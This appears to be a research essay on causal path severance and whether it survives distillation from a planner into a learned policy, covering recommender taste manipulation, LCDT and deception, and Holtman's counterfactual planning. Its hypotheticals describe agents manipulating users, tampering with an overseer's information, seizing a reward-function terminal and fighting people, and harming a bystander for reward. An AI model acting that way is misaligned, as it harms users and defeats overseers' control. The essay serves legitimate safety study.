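# Whether Causal Path Severance Survives When a Planner Is Distilled into a Learned Policy

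## Causal paths, planners and trained policies

Causal path severance is a technique for designing artificial agents. The designer picks one route by which an agent's actions could raise its score and leaves it out of the calculation that chooses or scores those actions, although the route still exists in the world. The usual example is a recommender system, a program that selects articles, videos or posts for a user's feed. A recommender scored by clicks can get them by showing people what they already like, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to serve. A designer may want only the first route to count, and so leave the second out of the calculation.

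Severance has a clear meaning for an agent that chooses each action using an explicit model of the world, because the designer can delete the causal path from that model. Many agents instead run a trained neural network that maps observations directly to actions, and some of these networks were trained to copy a slower, model-based agent. It is far from obvious that such a network preserves the deletion.

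The second route is a realistic concern. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes produce more engagement than others: a platform may hold more content that suits them, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild one. A system trained for long-term engagement scores higher if its users drift toward those tastes. Feeds can change opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned users of the social network X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and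 moved views on policy and current politics by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect. The experiment does not show that anyone trained the feed to change opinions, or that the change in opinion produced the extra engagement.

### Cutting an arrow

In a causal graph, each node stands for a variable and each arrow for a direct influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and the meat cooks according to the flame. An arrow runs from gas level to flame because, with the igniter pressed, turning up the gas by hand makes a bigger flame. If somebody pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, one predicts the result by replacing the flame's equation with a fixed value. This breaks every arrow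 into the flame but leaves the equation for the meat unchanged.

Fixing a variable removes the influence of all its causes at once, so severing a single path requires a more selective method. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described one in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. In his example, a drug gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, which may in turn affect the disease. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. The right calculation switches off only the arrow from drug to headache, so each patient takes the drug and as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without the drug. Setting all headaches to zero would give the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for those.

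The recommender works the same way. One arrow runs from the recommendation to today's clicks, another from the recommendation to the user's tastes, and a third from tastes to later clicks. Cutting the second arrow removes the change in tastes that the recommendation would cause, but tastes can still change for the user's own reasons. The designer must therefore assume some course for the tastes, called the baseline. Suppose article A would bring 6 clicks today and leave tastes unchanged, while article B would bring 3 today and shift tastes so that later clicks rise from 10 to 15. B has the higher full score, 18 to 16. With the arrow cut, both articles get the baseline's 10 later clicks, so A scores higher, 16 to 13.

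*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) argues for cutting the causal path, rather than penalizing changes to, say, people's tastes, when the thing at risk is "delicate". This means that it is hard to write a reward for and that deliberate action can easily push it somewhere bad. Political beliefs are an example, since there may be no proper ranking of them and it might be unethical to write one into a program. Another example is a market price, which the law may forbid an agent to try to move. The delicate part may also be the program that computes the reward. A penalty written into that program gives little protection, because an agent that rewrites the program can remove the penalty too.

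Carroll and colleagues use a penalty that doesn't require ranking tastes. They name some "safe shifts", such as the way tastes would drift under a random recommender, and penalize departures from them. Like the cut, this requires assuming a course that tastes would take. But under the penalty the system gains by keeping people close to that course, so it still has an incentive to steer them, whereas the cut removes the incentive to steer them toward that course or away from it.

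Both papers acknowledge that a system with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect of doing its job. Severance therefore protects users only where these side effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and regard it as hard to prove.

### From planner to policy

A planner works out each action afresh. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) describes TD-MPC2, a planner that controls simulated robots using a learned model of how the robot's situation responds to its actions. At every step, the planner samples hundreds of candidate action sequences and runs each one forward in the model. It adds up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate of the reward after the last step, then shifts its sampling toward the best candidates and repeats. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner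 starts again. In such a system, an engineer knows to cut a causal path in the model that scores the candidates, and every later choice then reflects the cut.

A policy maps observations to actions. It is now usually a neural network that produces an action in a single pass, and it does not have to compare possible futures. Its trained weights determine its responses, and no particular weight has to correspond to the causal arrow that the designer removed.

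Developers distill planners into policies mainly because planning is slow. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the choices of a slower teacher. On one suite of simulated control tasks, the student that Goh and colleagues trained needed about a seventeenth of the planner's time per decision, but its average return was 623, compared with the planner's 820. The student did about as well as the planner on one set of manipulation tasks, but on another it succeeded 19 percent of the time, compared with the planner's 65 percent. It also could not recover once it strayed outside the states in its teacher's demonstrations, so the system returns control to the planner in unfamiliar states. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) reports that on a simulated pick-and-place task, a network trained on a planner's discoveries could act without planning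 and achieve comparable success. It chose each action in 8.61 milliseconds instead of 34.25.

What passes from teacher to student is easiest to see in the training data. In *PlayPolicy* (2026), a robotics paper, the planner runs inside a learned world model, and each training example records the observation history $h$, the goal $g$ and the short action sequence $a^\star$ that the planner selected. Training then minimizes

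$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid h, g)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid h, g)$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to the planner's selection. The loss falls as that probability rises. The examples contain no rejected candidates, no predicted scores and no world model. *PlayPolicy* does not deal with severance, but the point carries over. If the teacher were a severing planner, a student trained like this would never receive the cut graph. It would receive a list of occasions on which the teacher chose A over B.

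A policy can also be trained without a planner, through reinforcement learning. The policy acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The designer can compute that score without the path, so that article B earns 13 instead of 18. Rewards seem able to determine which planner a policy comes to resemble. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained models from rewards alone and compared their decisions with those of several planners. Rewarding the final outcome gave behavior closest to a planner that optimizes over the whole task, and rewarding single steps gave behavior closest to one that looks a single step ahead. This is mildly encouraging for severance by reward, but the paper compared only decisions, and two systems can reach the same decisions by different rules.

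### Incentive and disposition

An incentive is a property of an objective, and it exists when influencing some variable can improve the score. Under the criterion Farquhar and colleagues use, a causal graph admits an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the action through that variable to the score. Cutting that chain removes the incentive, which anyone can confirm from the graph. A disposition is a property of a trained policy. It is what the policy would do across situations, including ones absent from its training, and there is no comparable graph for checking it.

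A trained policy can learn a preference that its objective gives no extra reward for, even when the reward contains no mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions with the correct answer at position A. The model was rewarded for correct answers, and the reward was accurate on the training set. Working out each answer would have earned the same reward as always picking A, so the objective gave the model no extra reward for favoring a position, but the trained model still favored A.

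A proof that an objective gives no incentive to change people's tastes therefore applies to the objective, and not necessarily to a policy trained on it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this limit in its own severing method, which removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step exploits of the reward but does not guarantee that the policy avoids them. The model might still pursue them because of a "character" it acquired by other means.

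### How the idea developed

Pearl's method measured influence. In 2016, Jessica Taylor turned the omission of a causal path into a rule for choosing actions in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, and credited the original idea to Chris Olah. One of her examples is an agent that maximizes a reward signal while ignoring any effect it has on the source code of the program that computes the reward, so it has no reason to rewrite that code.

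Five years later, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* extended the cut to the decisions of all other agents, and to the agent's own later decisions, to try to rule out deception. The proposal concerned an idealized reasoner that already had a causal model. In November 2021, Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* used it as a proof of concept in an argument about AI built by roughly current methods, which brought trained networks into the discussion.

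Farquhar and colleagues (2022) then treated Taylor's rule, along with several proposals against tampering with rewards or preferences, as special cases of one path-specific objective, which counts only the effects that bypass the delicate state. They trained small neural recommenders on such an objective in simulation. *MONA*, from a largely different team with the same lead author, applied a related cut to the reward training of language models. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites path-specific objectives as the existing method for removing an unwanted incentive to control a human's decision.

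Over about nine years, researchers moved the cut from a reasoning procedure to the training signal of a neural network. Both the 2022 paper and *MONA* prove the absence of an incentive, but the trained network's disposition still has to be determined by experiment.

### What would have to persist

A severing planner can be described by its behavior, without examining its internals. Its choice stays the same if we change how strongly a recommendation moves the user's tastes, or how much reward the changed tastes bring, while holding everything else fixed, including the baseline. Article B could raise later clicks to 15 or to 500, and the planner would still choose A by 16 to 13. The planner does respond to the tastes themselves, so a user who takes up cooking for her own reasons gets recipes. A policy that ignored tastes entirely would also be unaffected by those changes, but it would be a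 useless recommender. A faithful student therefore has to respond to the user's tastes without being swayed by how its recommendations might change them.

The student can know about the path as long as its choices don't depend on it. The agent in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* can keep an accurate model of its influence on others, because the cut applies only at the moment of decision. A capable student may be unable to avoid learning about the path. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned that environment's true causal dynamics.

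Agreement with the planner on the training data cannot settle that. The same paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution, and training for severance can be ambiguous in this way. Suppose every taste-shifting article in the data happened to carry a sensational headline. A student that learned to avoid sensational headlines could match the planner perfectly. If the data contained no taste-shifting articles, so could a student that maximized total clicks. Both students may go wrong on a soberly titled article that shifts tastes. Severance has to hold even when the path runs through content or users unlike those in the data.

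Training may also continue after the student has learned to match the planner. An operator might tune the policy on real clicks, which puts the missing path back into the score, or run several versions and keep the one that retains the most users. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in a toy world to pursue one object and then another, and tries to predict from that history what they will pursue outside training. The equivalent test for a distilled recommender is to offer it A and B again after the tuning on clicks, and check whether it still chooses A however much B would raise the score by changing users' tastes.

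## How a severing planner chooses an action

The most sweeping cut is "lonely" causal decision theory, or LCDT, from *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Deception is hard to define precisely enough to forbid directly, so LCDT has the agent ignore all its influence over other agents when it chooses an action. Such an agent has nothing to gain from misleading a listener, because it gives no weight to how its words affect them.

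### Cutting the links to other decisions

The LCDT agent starts with a causal model of the situation, a graph like those in the previous section but with some nodes tagged as an agent's decisions. It finds every path from its current action to another tagged node, including its own later decisions, and deletes the last arrow on each path. For example, if the agent shouts at a passer-by, it deletes the arrow from the sound to the passer-by's next decision, but in the model the sound can still start an avalanche.

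That decision now lacks one of its causes, and the model needs something to fill the gap. LCDT uses a fixed prior, a probability distribution over the agent's own action that doesn't depend on what the agent goes on to choose. With $A$ for the agent's action, $H$ for the person's decision and $p$ for the prior, the cut model contains

$$P_{\text{cut}}(H=h)=\sum_{a'} p(a')\,P(H=h\mid A=a').$$

In the cut model, the person responds to an average over the things the agent might have done. Suppose the person opens a door with probability 0.9 if the agent asks and 0.1 otherwise, and the prior probability of asking is 0.5. In the cut model, the door opens with probability 0.5 whether or not the agent asks.

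Once the model is cut, the agent chooses by causal decision theory, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises as "Choose the action with the best causal effect." The agent sets each possible action by intervention in the cut model and computes the expected score of its consequences. It then picks the action with the highest expected score and carries it out in the real world.

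The post's Iterated Imitation problem shows what the cut changes. An agent plays several rounds with a person and scores a point whenever it picks the same action as the person. In every round but the last, it knows in advance what the person will pick. In the last round, the person picks at random unless the agent has missed every earlier round, in which case the person copies the agent's final pick. As an illustration, suppose there are five rounds and a match in the last is worth 20 points instead of one. Matching in the first four rounds gives the agent 4 points plus an even chance of 20, or 14 on average. Deliberately missing all four guarantees 20. An ordinary causal planner therefore misses the first four rounds so that the person will copy it in the fifth.

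LCDT deletes the arrows from the agent's picks to the person's final pick. The planner then gives each final action a prior probability of one half, whatever the agent does, so the last round adds an expected 10 points to every plan. Deliberately missing now has an expected total of 10 points and matching has 14, so the agent matches.

Severing causal paths through agents' decisions greatly limits what an LCDT agent can do. It cannot usefully ask anyone to open a door, and if its only reward is a person's approval, all its actions score the same. It can still make long-term plans, such as starting to build a factory that will pay off years later, as long as no agent's decision lies on the path to the payoff.

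LCDT also treats honest and dishonest influence alike. *The Veto Variable* considers an agent that can make a human override less likely either by behaving well where the overseer can see it or by tampering with what the overseer sees. Both routes run through the overseer's information, so a test that looks for any path through that variable flags both. The paper identifies tampering by cutting the route through the agent's actual conduct and checking whether the incentive to control the information survives. A more selective cut could therefore remove the tampering and leave the honest route open, whereas LCDT closes both.

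### The burnt kite

In the discussion under the post, Joe Collman objected that the cut model can be inconsistent. For example, suppose an LCDT agent is near a man flying a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. The man can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, and the model assigns each a probability of one third. When the agent considers burning the kite, the arrow from that action to the man's decision is missing, so the model still assigns a probability of two thirds to the man moving the kite left or right, even though the kite would no longer exist.

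Collman argued that the problem is general because almost any action with consequences changes, at least slightly, what somebody can do next. An LCDT agent must then either assume its actions have no effect or plan with an incoherent model.

Evan Hubinger was willing to "bite the bullet" and asked what harm the incoherence would do. The agent learns its world model without the cut, and the contradiction appears only when it makes a decision. Collman suggested that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because in the cut model its future self keeps making the same decisions regardless. More generally, it might accept terrible side effects on people for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger granted this, but replied that LCDT was meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not one with good goals, and that an LCDT agent that was going to delete itself would do so in training,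 where its developers could see and correct the problem.

That reply works only for an agent that actually runs LCDT. Such an agent has no reason to behave well when observed and badly afterwards, so its behavior in training is a fair guide to its behavior in deployment. We can't assume the same of a network that has only learned to match an LCDT agent's choices.

Koen Holtman, who had published a related family of designs earlier in 2021, thought "incoherent" was the wrong word, because a causal model still returns a score for every action after it has been cut. In Holtman's picture, the planner is like a mime making the right gestures for flying a kite that isn't there. The scores may be garbage, particularly if the cut gives the model's equations inputs far from the data they were fitted to.

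Holtman is right about the mathematics, but another of Collman's examples is harder to dismiss. If the graph has an arrow directly from "delete yourself" to "available memory", deletion looks useful. If the path instead goes through "memory used by my future self", and that node counts as part of an agent, the cut removes the benefit. Both graphs correctly describe the same computer, so two engineers could choose different ones and get planners that behave differently.

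### People without tags

LCDT depends on which parts of the model are tagged as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of untagged neurons and muscles, there is no arrow to cut. The agent can then work out which sounds produce which movements and choose its sounds accordingly. It would be deceiving the person without modelling them as an agent, and the post concedes that LCDT would allow this.

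A model learned from data makes the problem worse, because nobody chose its nodes with tagging in mind. Holtman pointed out that one node may represent the vases, the conveyor belts and the people in a room together. But he expected even imperfect tagging to suppress some kinds of manipulation.

Even with correct tags, the agent can still change what a person's decision does. In another of Collman's examples, a person chooses between two buttons and the agent swaps the wiring behind them. The cut doesn't apply because the agent hasn't changed the person's decision, but the person who presses A now gets B. The post's defenders answered that an LCDT agent would have no motive to hide the rewiring. This makes the swap easier to catch, but the agent can still carry it out.

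A rule for finding the agents would help, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible one. It defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm qualifies because it would change its price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, while a rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A policy with frozen weights generally would not adapt either, just as an existing thermostat carries on as before if someone rewires its heater to cool the room. The paper therefore counts the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. This is awkward because a tagger that followed the definition strictly would leave a frozen chatbot untagged, and an LCDT agent could then plan to manipulate people through it.

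### Planning in a deliberately false world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a general method that includes LCDT as a special case. The agent collects observations in a "learning world", which may be the real one, and uses them to build a "planning world" that differs from reality in a way the agent's designer has chosen. It finds the best action in the planning world, then performs that action in the learning world.

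The main example is a paperclip-making agent with an input terminal, through which people can send it an improved reward function. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a reward function that returns $10^{10000}$ at every step. A planner with an accurate model takes over the terminal. The reward is so large that the planner would fight anyone in its way even with a 1 percent chance of winning.

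Holtman removes this incentive by redrawing arrows in the planning world's causal diagram so that the terminal's current reward function scores all future steps, even if the terminal later shows a different one. Installing the huge reward function would then mean making 10 fewer paperclips in this step with no gain in the next, so the agent makes paperclips. When people do send a new function, the agent uses it in its next planning world. The agent therefore follows the update, although it had no reason to cause or prevent the update.

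In LCDT's cut model, people fail to react to things that happen in front of them. In Holtman's planning world, people and objects behave normally, and only the software inside the agent's own computer differs from reality. A computer could easily run different software, so this world is more coherent than LCDT's. Strange things can still happen in such a world. In earlier simulations of a similar agent, the people in the planning world ended up attacking the agent because their terminal didn't work.

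Holtman also considered getting the same behavior without a planner at decision time. In theory, one could reward a learning system for taking the action the planner would take, but he warned that training might take impractically long.

### Holding the delicate state at its baseline

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues lets the designer choose which part of the world to protect. That part is the delicate state, written $\mathbf{Z}$. The designer also names a default action $\bar a$, and the planner chooses

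$$a^\star=\arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}\right].$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $\pi$ is the policy that the planner expects to follow at later steps, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the course that the delicate state would take after the default action. An ordinary planner has $\mathbf{Z}_a$ in that position, the course that the delicate state would take after the action under consideration. (Strictly, the objective is the gain over the default action, but subtracting the same amount from every candidate doesn't change their order.)

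In a simulator, the planner can compute this with two runs. In the first, it takes the default action and records what happens to the delicate state. In the second, it takes the candidate action with the same chance events, but uses the recorded values wherever the delicate state affects anything. The rest of the world responds to the candidate action as usual. Estimating the same quantity from real data is much harder and needs further assumptions.

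Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to produce the recording, or baseline. A policy baseline simulates the delicate state under a policy the designer trusts, such as a recommender policy that picks articles at random. They call a policy baseline the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulator of the whole system. A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to move, such as "each user's favorite topic becomes slightly more attractive at every step". A fixed baseline holds the delicate state at its present value, which makes sense when the designer expects it to change little.

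The baseline must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly. If the designer sets it to the course the delicate state actually takes under the agent's own policy, the ordinary objective returns. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* shows the odd results of a baseline that depends on the agent's own choices. In its example, an agent gets a reward of 10 for making paperclips if its shutdown button stays unpressed, or 10 for shutting down immediately if someone presses the button. Making paperclips causes someone to press it. If the agent settles on making paperclips, the calculation treats the button as pressed, and shutting down looks better. If it settles on shutting down, the calculation treats the button as unpressed, and making paperclips looks better. The agent's two other options are also unstable, and the only solution is to toss a fair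 coin between making paperclips and shutting down.

Choosing the baseline in advance avoids that circle but not the problem with the burnt kite. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) had proposed a recommender that chooses posts by predicting what users would click if their opinions stayed as they were. Stuart Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, test the idea on a game company that picks opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, overpriced mace comes to overrate the mace and also learns how to fight with one. If the designer cuts only the path through the player's ranking of weapons, the planner must predict what a player would buy who had learned to use the mace but hadn't come to overrate it. The data contain no such player, because the two changes always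 occur together.

The cut works if the planner's model attributes the purchase to the player's ranking. A model that attributes it to the player's skill fits the data equally well, but with that model the planner keeps promoting the mace. A severing planner therefore needs a model that is correct about situations that never happen. Otherwise the cut can fail in the planner, and a student that copies the planner perfectly will fail in the same way.

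### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their objective with a small gridworld in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and trying to take it has no effect while they are there. Completing either route ends the episode. The agent can also push the person into the river, which gives no reward but clears the short route. The person's position is the delicate state.

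If the person is already in the river, both planners take the short way for 10. They differ when the person is on the path. An ordinary planner barges and then takes the short way. A severing planner with a fixed baseline scores every plan in a model where the person never moves, so the short way stays blocked even after barging. These are the returns that follow from the payoffs when the person starts on the path:

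| Plan | Ordinary return | Severed return | Severed return with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then short way | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then long way | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The severing planner has no reason to follow the plan that earned the ordinary planner 10. But without discounting, it is indifferent between taking the long way at once and barging first, because in its model barging only uses up a step, which doesn't reduce its total reward. Farquhar and colleagues report that their severed agent takes the long way, but the payoffs alone don't guarantee that choice.

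The tie matters because the planner replans at every step. If it breaks the tie by barging, the person lands in the river. At the next step, the planner takes the person being in the river as its new baseline and collects 10 by the short way. It has then done what the ordinary planner would do, although it never planned that sequence.

A discount breaks the tie. If a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much, the long way is worth 1 if the planner takes it immediately and 0.9 if it barges first. The ordinary planner still barges, since the short way is worth 9 after the delay. The severing planner leaves the person alone, but only because barging would delay its reward.

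### Indifference and care

A small extra reward can overturn that margin of 0.1. Suppose barging into the person also shook loose some coins worth 0.2. Barging and then taking the long way would bring 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so the severing planner would push the person into the river for the coins. The cut removes the person's position as a means to the ice cream, but it places no value on the person staying dry.

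Holtman describes the same weakness in his own design. His paperclip agent is indifferent to the signal from its input terminal, but it could still take the terminal apart and make paperclips from the metal. His remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a supply of scrap nearby that is easier to get, so that taking the terminal apart is never worth the effort. Discounting has the same effect in the gridworld.

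Farquhar and colleagues note that a penalty for barging would make the planner avoid it in their simple gridworld, but not in the harder cases the cut is meant for. The cut also lets the planner adapt. When they made the agent act at random one time in ten, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way, since the person was already in the river. A planner that tried to avoid benefiting from the person's absence would still have taken the long way, even though this would have helped no one.

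Indifference can be very useful in a recommender. In Holtman's example, a site suggests five posts, one at a time, to a visitor who leaves at the first one they don't click. The visitor clicks a cat post with probability 0.5. They click a panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading one changes their tastes so that they click every later panda post. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary planner shows pandas. The severing planner calculates with the visitor's tastes held fixed, which lowers the panda average to about 0.66, so it shows cats.

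### What the cut leaves unchanged

The path-specific formula makes precise the earlier point that a severing planner's choice ignores how strongly its actions move the delicate state. Let $J_M(a)$ be the severed score of action $a$ in a world $M$. This score depends only on how rewards and the rest of the world respond to an action together with a given course of the delicate state, and on the course the delicate state takes under the default action. The effects of non-default actions on the delicate state therefore do not change the score.

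Now take a second world $M'$ that matches $M$ in both respects but differs in how the delicate state responds to actions other than the default. Then

$$J_M(a)=J_{M'}(a)\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

so the planner ranks the actions identically in both worlds. Starting from the same state, and with the same rule for breaking ties, it makes the same choice. This invariance is the property that must survive distillation.

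In the gridworld, suppose that barging succeeds only with probability $p$. The severing planner compares 1 with 0.9 whatever $p$ is, so it always takes the long way. The ordinary planner compares 1 with $0.9\,(10p + 1 - p)$, assuming it takes the long way if barging fails, and it barges when $p$ exceeds about 1.2 percent. Sweeping $p$ from 0 to 1 therefore separates the two planners, which choose the same action only when $p$ is below that threshold.

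The restriction to non-default actions matters because the baseline can depend on how people respond to the default action. Suppose the baseline comes from a recommender that picks articles at random, and users become more impressionable in general. Their tastes drift faster under the random recommender too, so the baseline changes, and the severing planner may properly choose a different action. This cannot happen with a fixed baseline. LCDT gives a weaker guarantee, because its prior averages over the person's responses to all the agent's possible actions. If the person in the earlier example became certain to open the door when asked, the probability of an open door in the cut model would rise from 0.5 to 0.55. Asking would still not affect the door in that model, but the agent might now prefer another action that is useful only if the door is open.

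A planner learns about a change in $p$ through its model, but a student with frozen weights has only its observations. If none of them reveal $p$, the student will make the same choice at every value of $p$, for the same reason that the thermostat ignores the rewired heater. This is not evidence that the causal path has been cut. The property therefore has to hold for changes the student can observe, such as a sign on the path showing how easily this person gives way. A faithful student still takes the long way after reading the sign, but takes the short way when it observes that the person is already in the river.

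## What a policy learns by imitating a severing planner

The simplest way to distill a severing planner is to run it, record its choices and train a student network to predict them. Roboticists call this behavior cloning. Training minimizes the same logarithmic loss as in *PlayPolicy*, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives this loss for any student that outputs probabilities. If the planner never randomizes, the loss can fall to zero, which happens when the student gives probability 1 to the planner's choice at every recorded step.

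The loss is computed only on the recorded steps, so a student that computes the severed score gets the same loss as one that looks up the same answers in a memorized table.

The planner's behavior also determines which situations the records contain. In the barging world of the previous section, an ordinary planner pushes the person into the river, so its records include the results of a push. A severing planner's records contain no pushes, because it leaves the person alone. The more reliably a planner ignores the severed path, the less its student can learn about that path from the records.

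### Four rules from one lesson

Take the severing planner in that world, with a fixed baseline, a discount of 0.9 and no random errors. The person starts on the short path in every run. The planner always takes the long way, so the records contain a single lesson: when a person is on the path, take the long way. At least four rules fit it:

- Always go the long way.
- Never push people, and otherwise get as much reward as possible.
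- Never harm people, and otherwise get as much reward as possible.
- Ignore your own effect on the person, and otherwise get as much reward as possible.

Only "ignore your own effect" severs the causal path. The others are substitute rules that match the planner's choices on the training data without severing the path.

The rules differ in three new cases. In the first, the person is already off the path when the agent arrives. In the second, the agent can use a step to ring a bell, and the person will move aside. In the third, the long way ends at a gate. As the agent passes through, the gate swings open and knocks the person into the river, and by then the agent can't turn back. "Push" means the agent's own pushing action, so the gate knocking the person in doesn't count as one.

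| | Person already off the path | Bell would make the person step aside | Gate would knock the person into the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severing planner** | Short way | Long way | Long way |
| Always go the long way | Long way | Long way | Long way |
| Never push people | Short way | Ring, then short way | Long way |
| Never harm people | Short way | Ring, then short way | Stay put |
| Ignore your own effect | Short way | Long way | Long way |

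The payoffs explain the bell column. Ringing and then taking the short way is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 1 for the long way, so any rule that permits ringing and accounts for its effect will ring the bell. In the severing planner's model, the person stays where they are even after the bell rings, so ringing only wastes a step.

Ringing a polite bell to get a person to move is harmless, but a student that does so is still using the person's position as a means to the ice cream, which the cut was supposed to prevent. The rule "never push people" would permit the bell, and it would also permit a false fire alarm.

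In the gate case, most people would prefer the student that stays put, so a student can behave better by departing from the planner. But the proof that the planner has no incentive to move people then no longer applies to the student.

The previous section separated a severing planner from an ordinary one by varying the probability that a push succeeds. That test cannot separate these four rules, because a policy following any of them takes the long way at every value. Varying the probability that the bell works does separate them. By the same arithmetic, a policy following "never push" or "never harm" starts ringing the bell once that probability exceeds about 1.2 percent, while one following "ignore your own effect" never rings it. So the invariance has to hold for every way of moving the person, including ways the teacher never had.

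Mistakes by the planner help a little. If it sometimes pushes the person by accident, it then takes the short way, which adds a second kind of example to the records, one that contradicts "always go the long way". The records should show the action the planner intended, or the student will learn the mistakes as well. No number of these accidents would contradict the two rules about pushing and harming, but a single recorded case with a bell would contradict both.

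No published experiment appears to have distilled a severing planner and then tested the student under distribution shift. The closest trained agents are the simulated recommenders of Farquhar and colleagues, which learned from path-specific rewards rather than by imitating a planner. The evidence about distillation is therefore indirect, coming from theorems about imitation and from students whose teachers severed no causal paths.

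### What the error bounds cover

Theorists of imitation have mostly studied how much reward a student loses through its mistakes. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the loss can grow with the square of the length of a run. Suppose a run has 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, and the student errs in one in a thousand of the situations its teacher visits. It has roughly a 10 percent chance of making a mistake during a run. A mistake may take it somewhere the teacher never went, where it has learned nothing and may lose all the remaining points. The expected loss can therefore reach about 10 points out of 100, or about 40 out of 200 if runs are twice as long.

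Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy the next year called DAgger. The algorithm lets the student act, records what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reaches, and continues training with those records added. DAgger's error bound grows only in proportion to the length of the run, provided that the teacher could recover easily from any single wrong action.

A planner suits DAgger well because it is a program and can label any number of states. In the barging world, though, the extra labels would add almost nothing. A student following any of the four rules stays in situations the planner has already visited, so DAgger keeps collecting the same labels for the same states. A half-trained student may bump into the person by mistake, and the planner's labels would then teach it to use the short way when the person is in the river. The training world contains no bell, so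 DAgger can't collect labels for ringing one.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revised the older picture. They proved that for a teacher that never randomizes, training on the logarithmic loss above gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J(\pi^\star)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the expected total rewards of the teacher and the student, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could turn out to be. The length of the run doesn't appear explicitly in the bound. If every step can earn a point, $R$ and the bound both grow in proportion to the length rather than to its square.

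The improvement comes from counting whole runs instead of single steps. Until the student first departs from the teacher, both are in the same situations, so the chance that a run contains a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. In a run with a departure, the student falls short of the teacher by at most $R$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot, the student's shortfall didn't grow as the runs lengthened from 50 steps to 500.

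The result requires that the teacher's policy be among those the student could learn, and that the number of possible policies not grow quickly with the length of the run, which usually means the student must use the same weights at every step. If the teacher randomizes, the error shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Foster and colleagues also show that methods like DAgger cannot do better in general under these conditions, but still expect interaction with the teacher to help in practice for other reasons.

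If the student is one of the four rules, so that $|\Pi|=4$, and we take $R=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 recorded runs, then by the bound the student's expected reward falls short of the planner's by at most about 0.04. All four rules satisfy this bound, because each earns exactly what the planner earns in the training world. More recorded runs would tighten the bound without favoring any of the rules.

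A second gap is that a bound on the shortfall in reward limits only how much worse the student can do, and a student that abandons the cut does better. If $J$ counts the real reward without a discount, the severing planner earns 1 and a student that pushes the person aside earns 10, so the shortfall is −9, which satisfies any such bound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that bounds on cost are generally weaker than bounds on how far the student's trajectory strays from the teacher's. The proof by Foster and colleagues bounds the difference between whole trajectories, so it would rule out frequent pushing in the training world, but it doesn't apply to a world with a bell.

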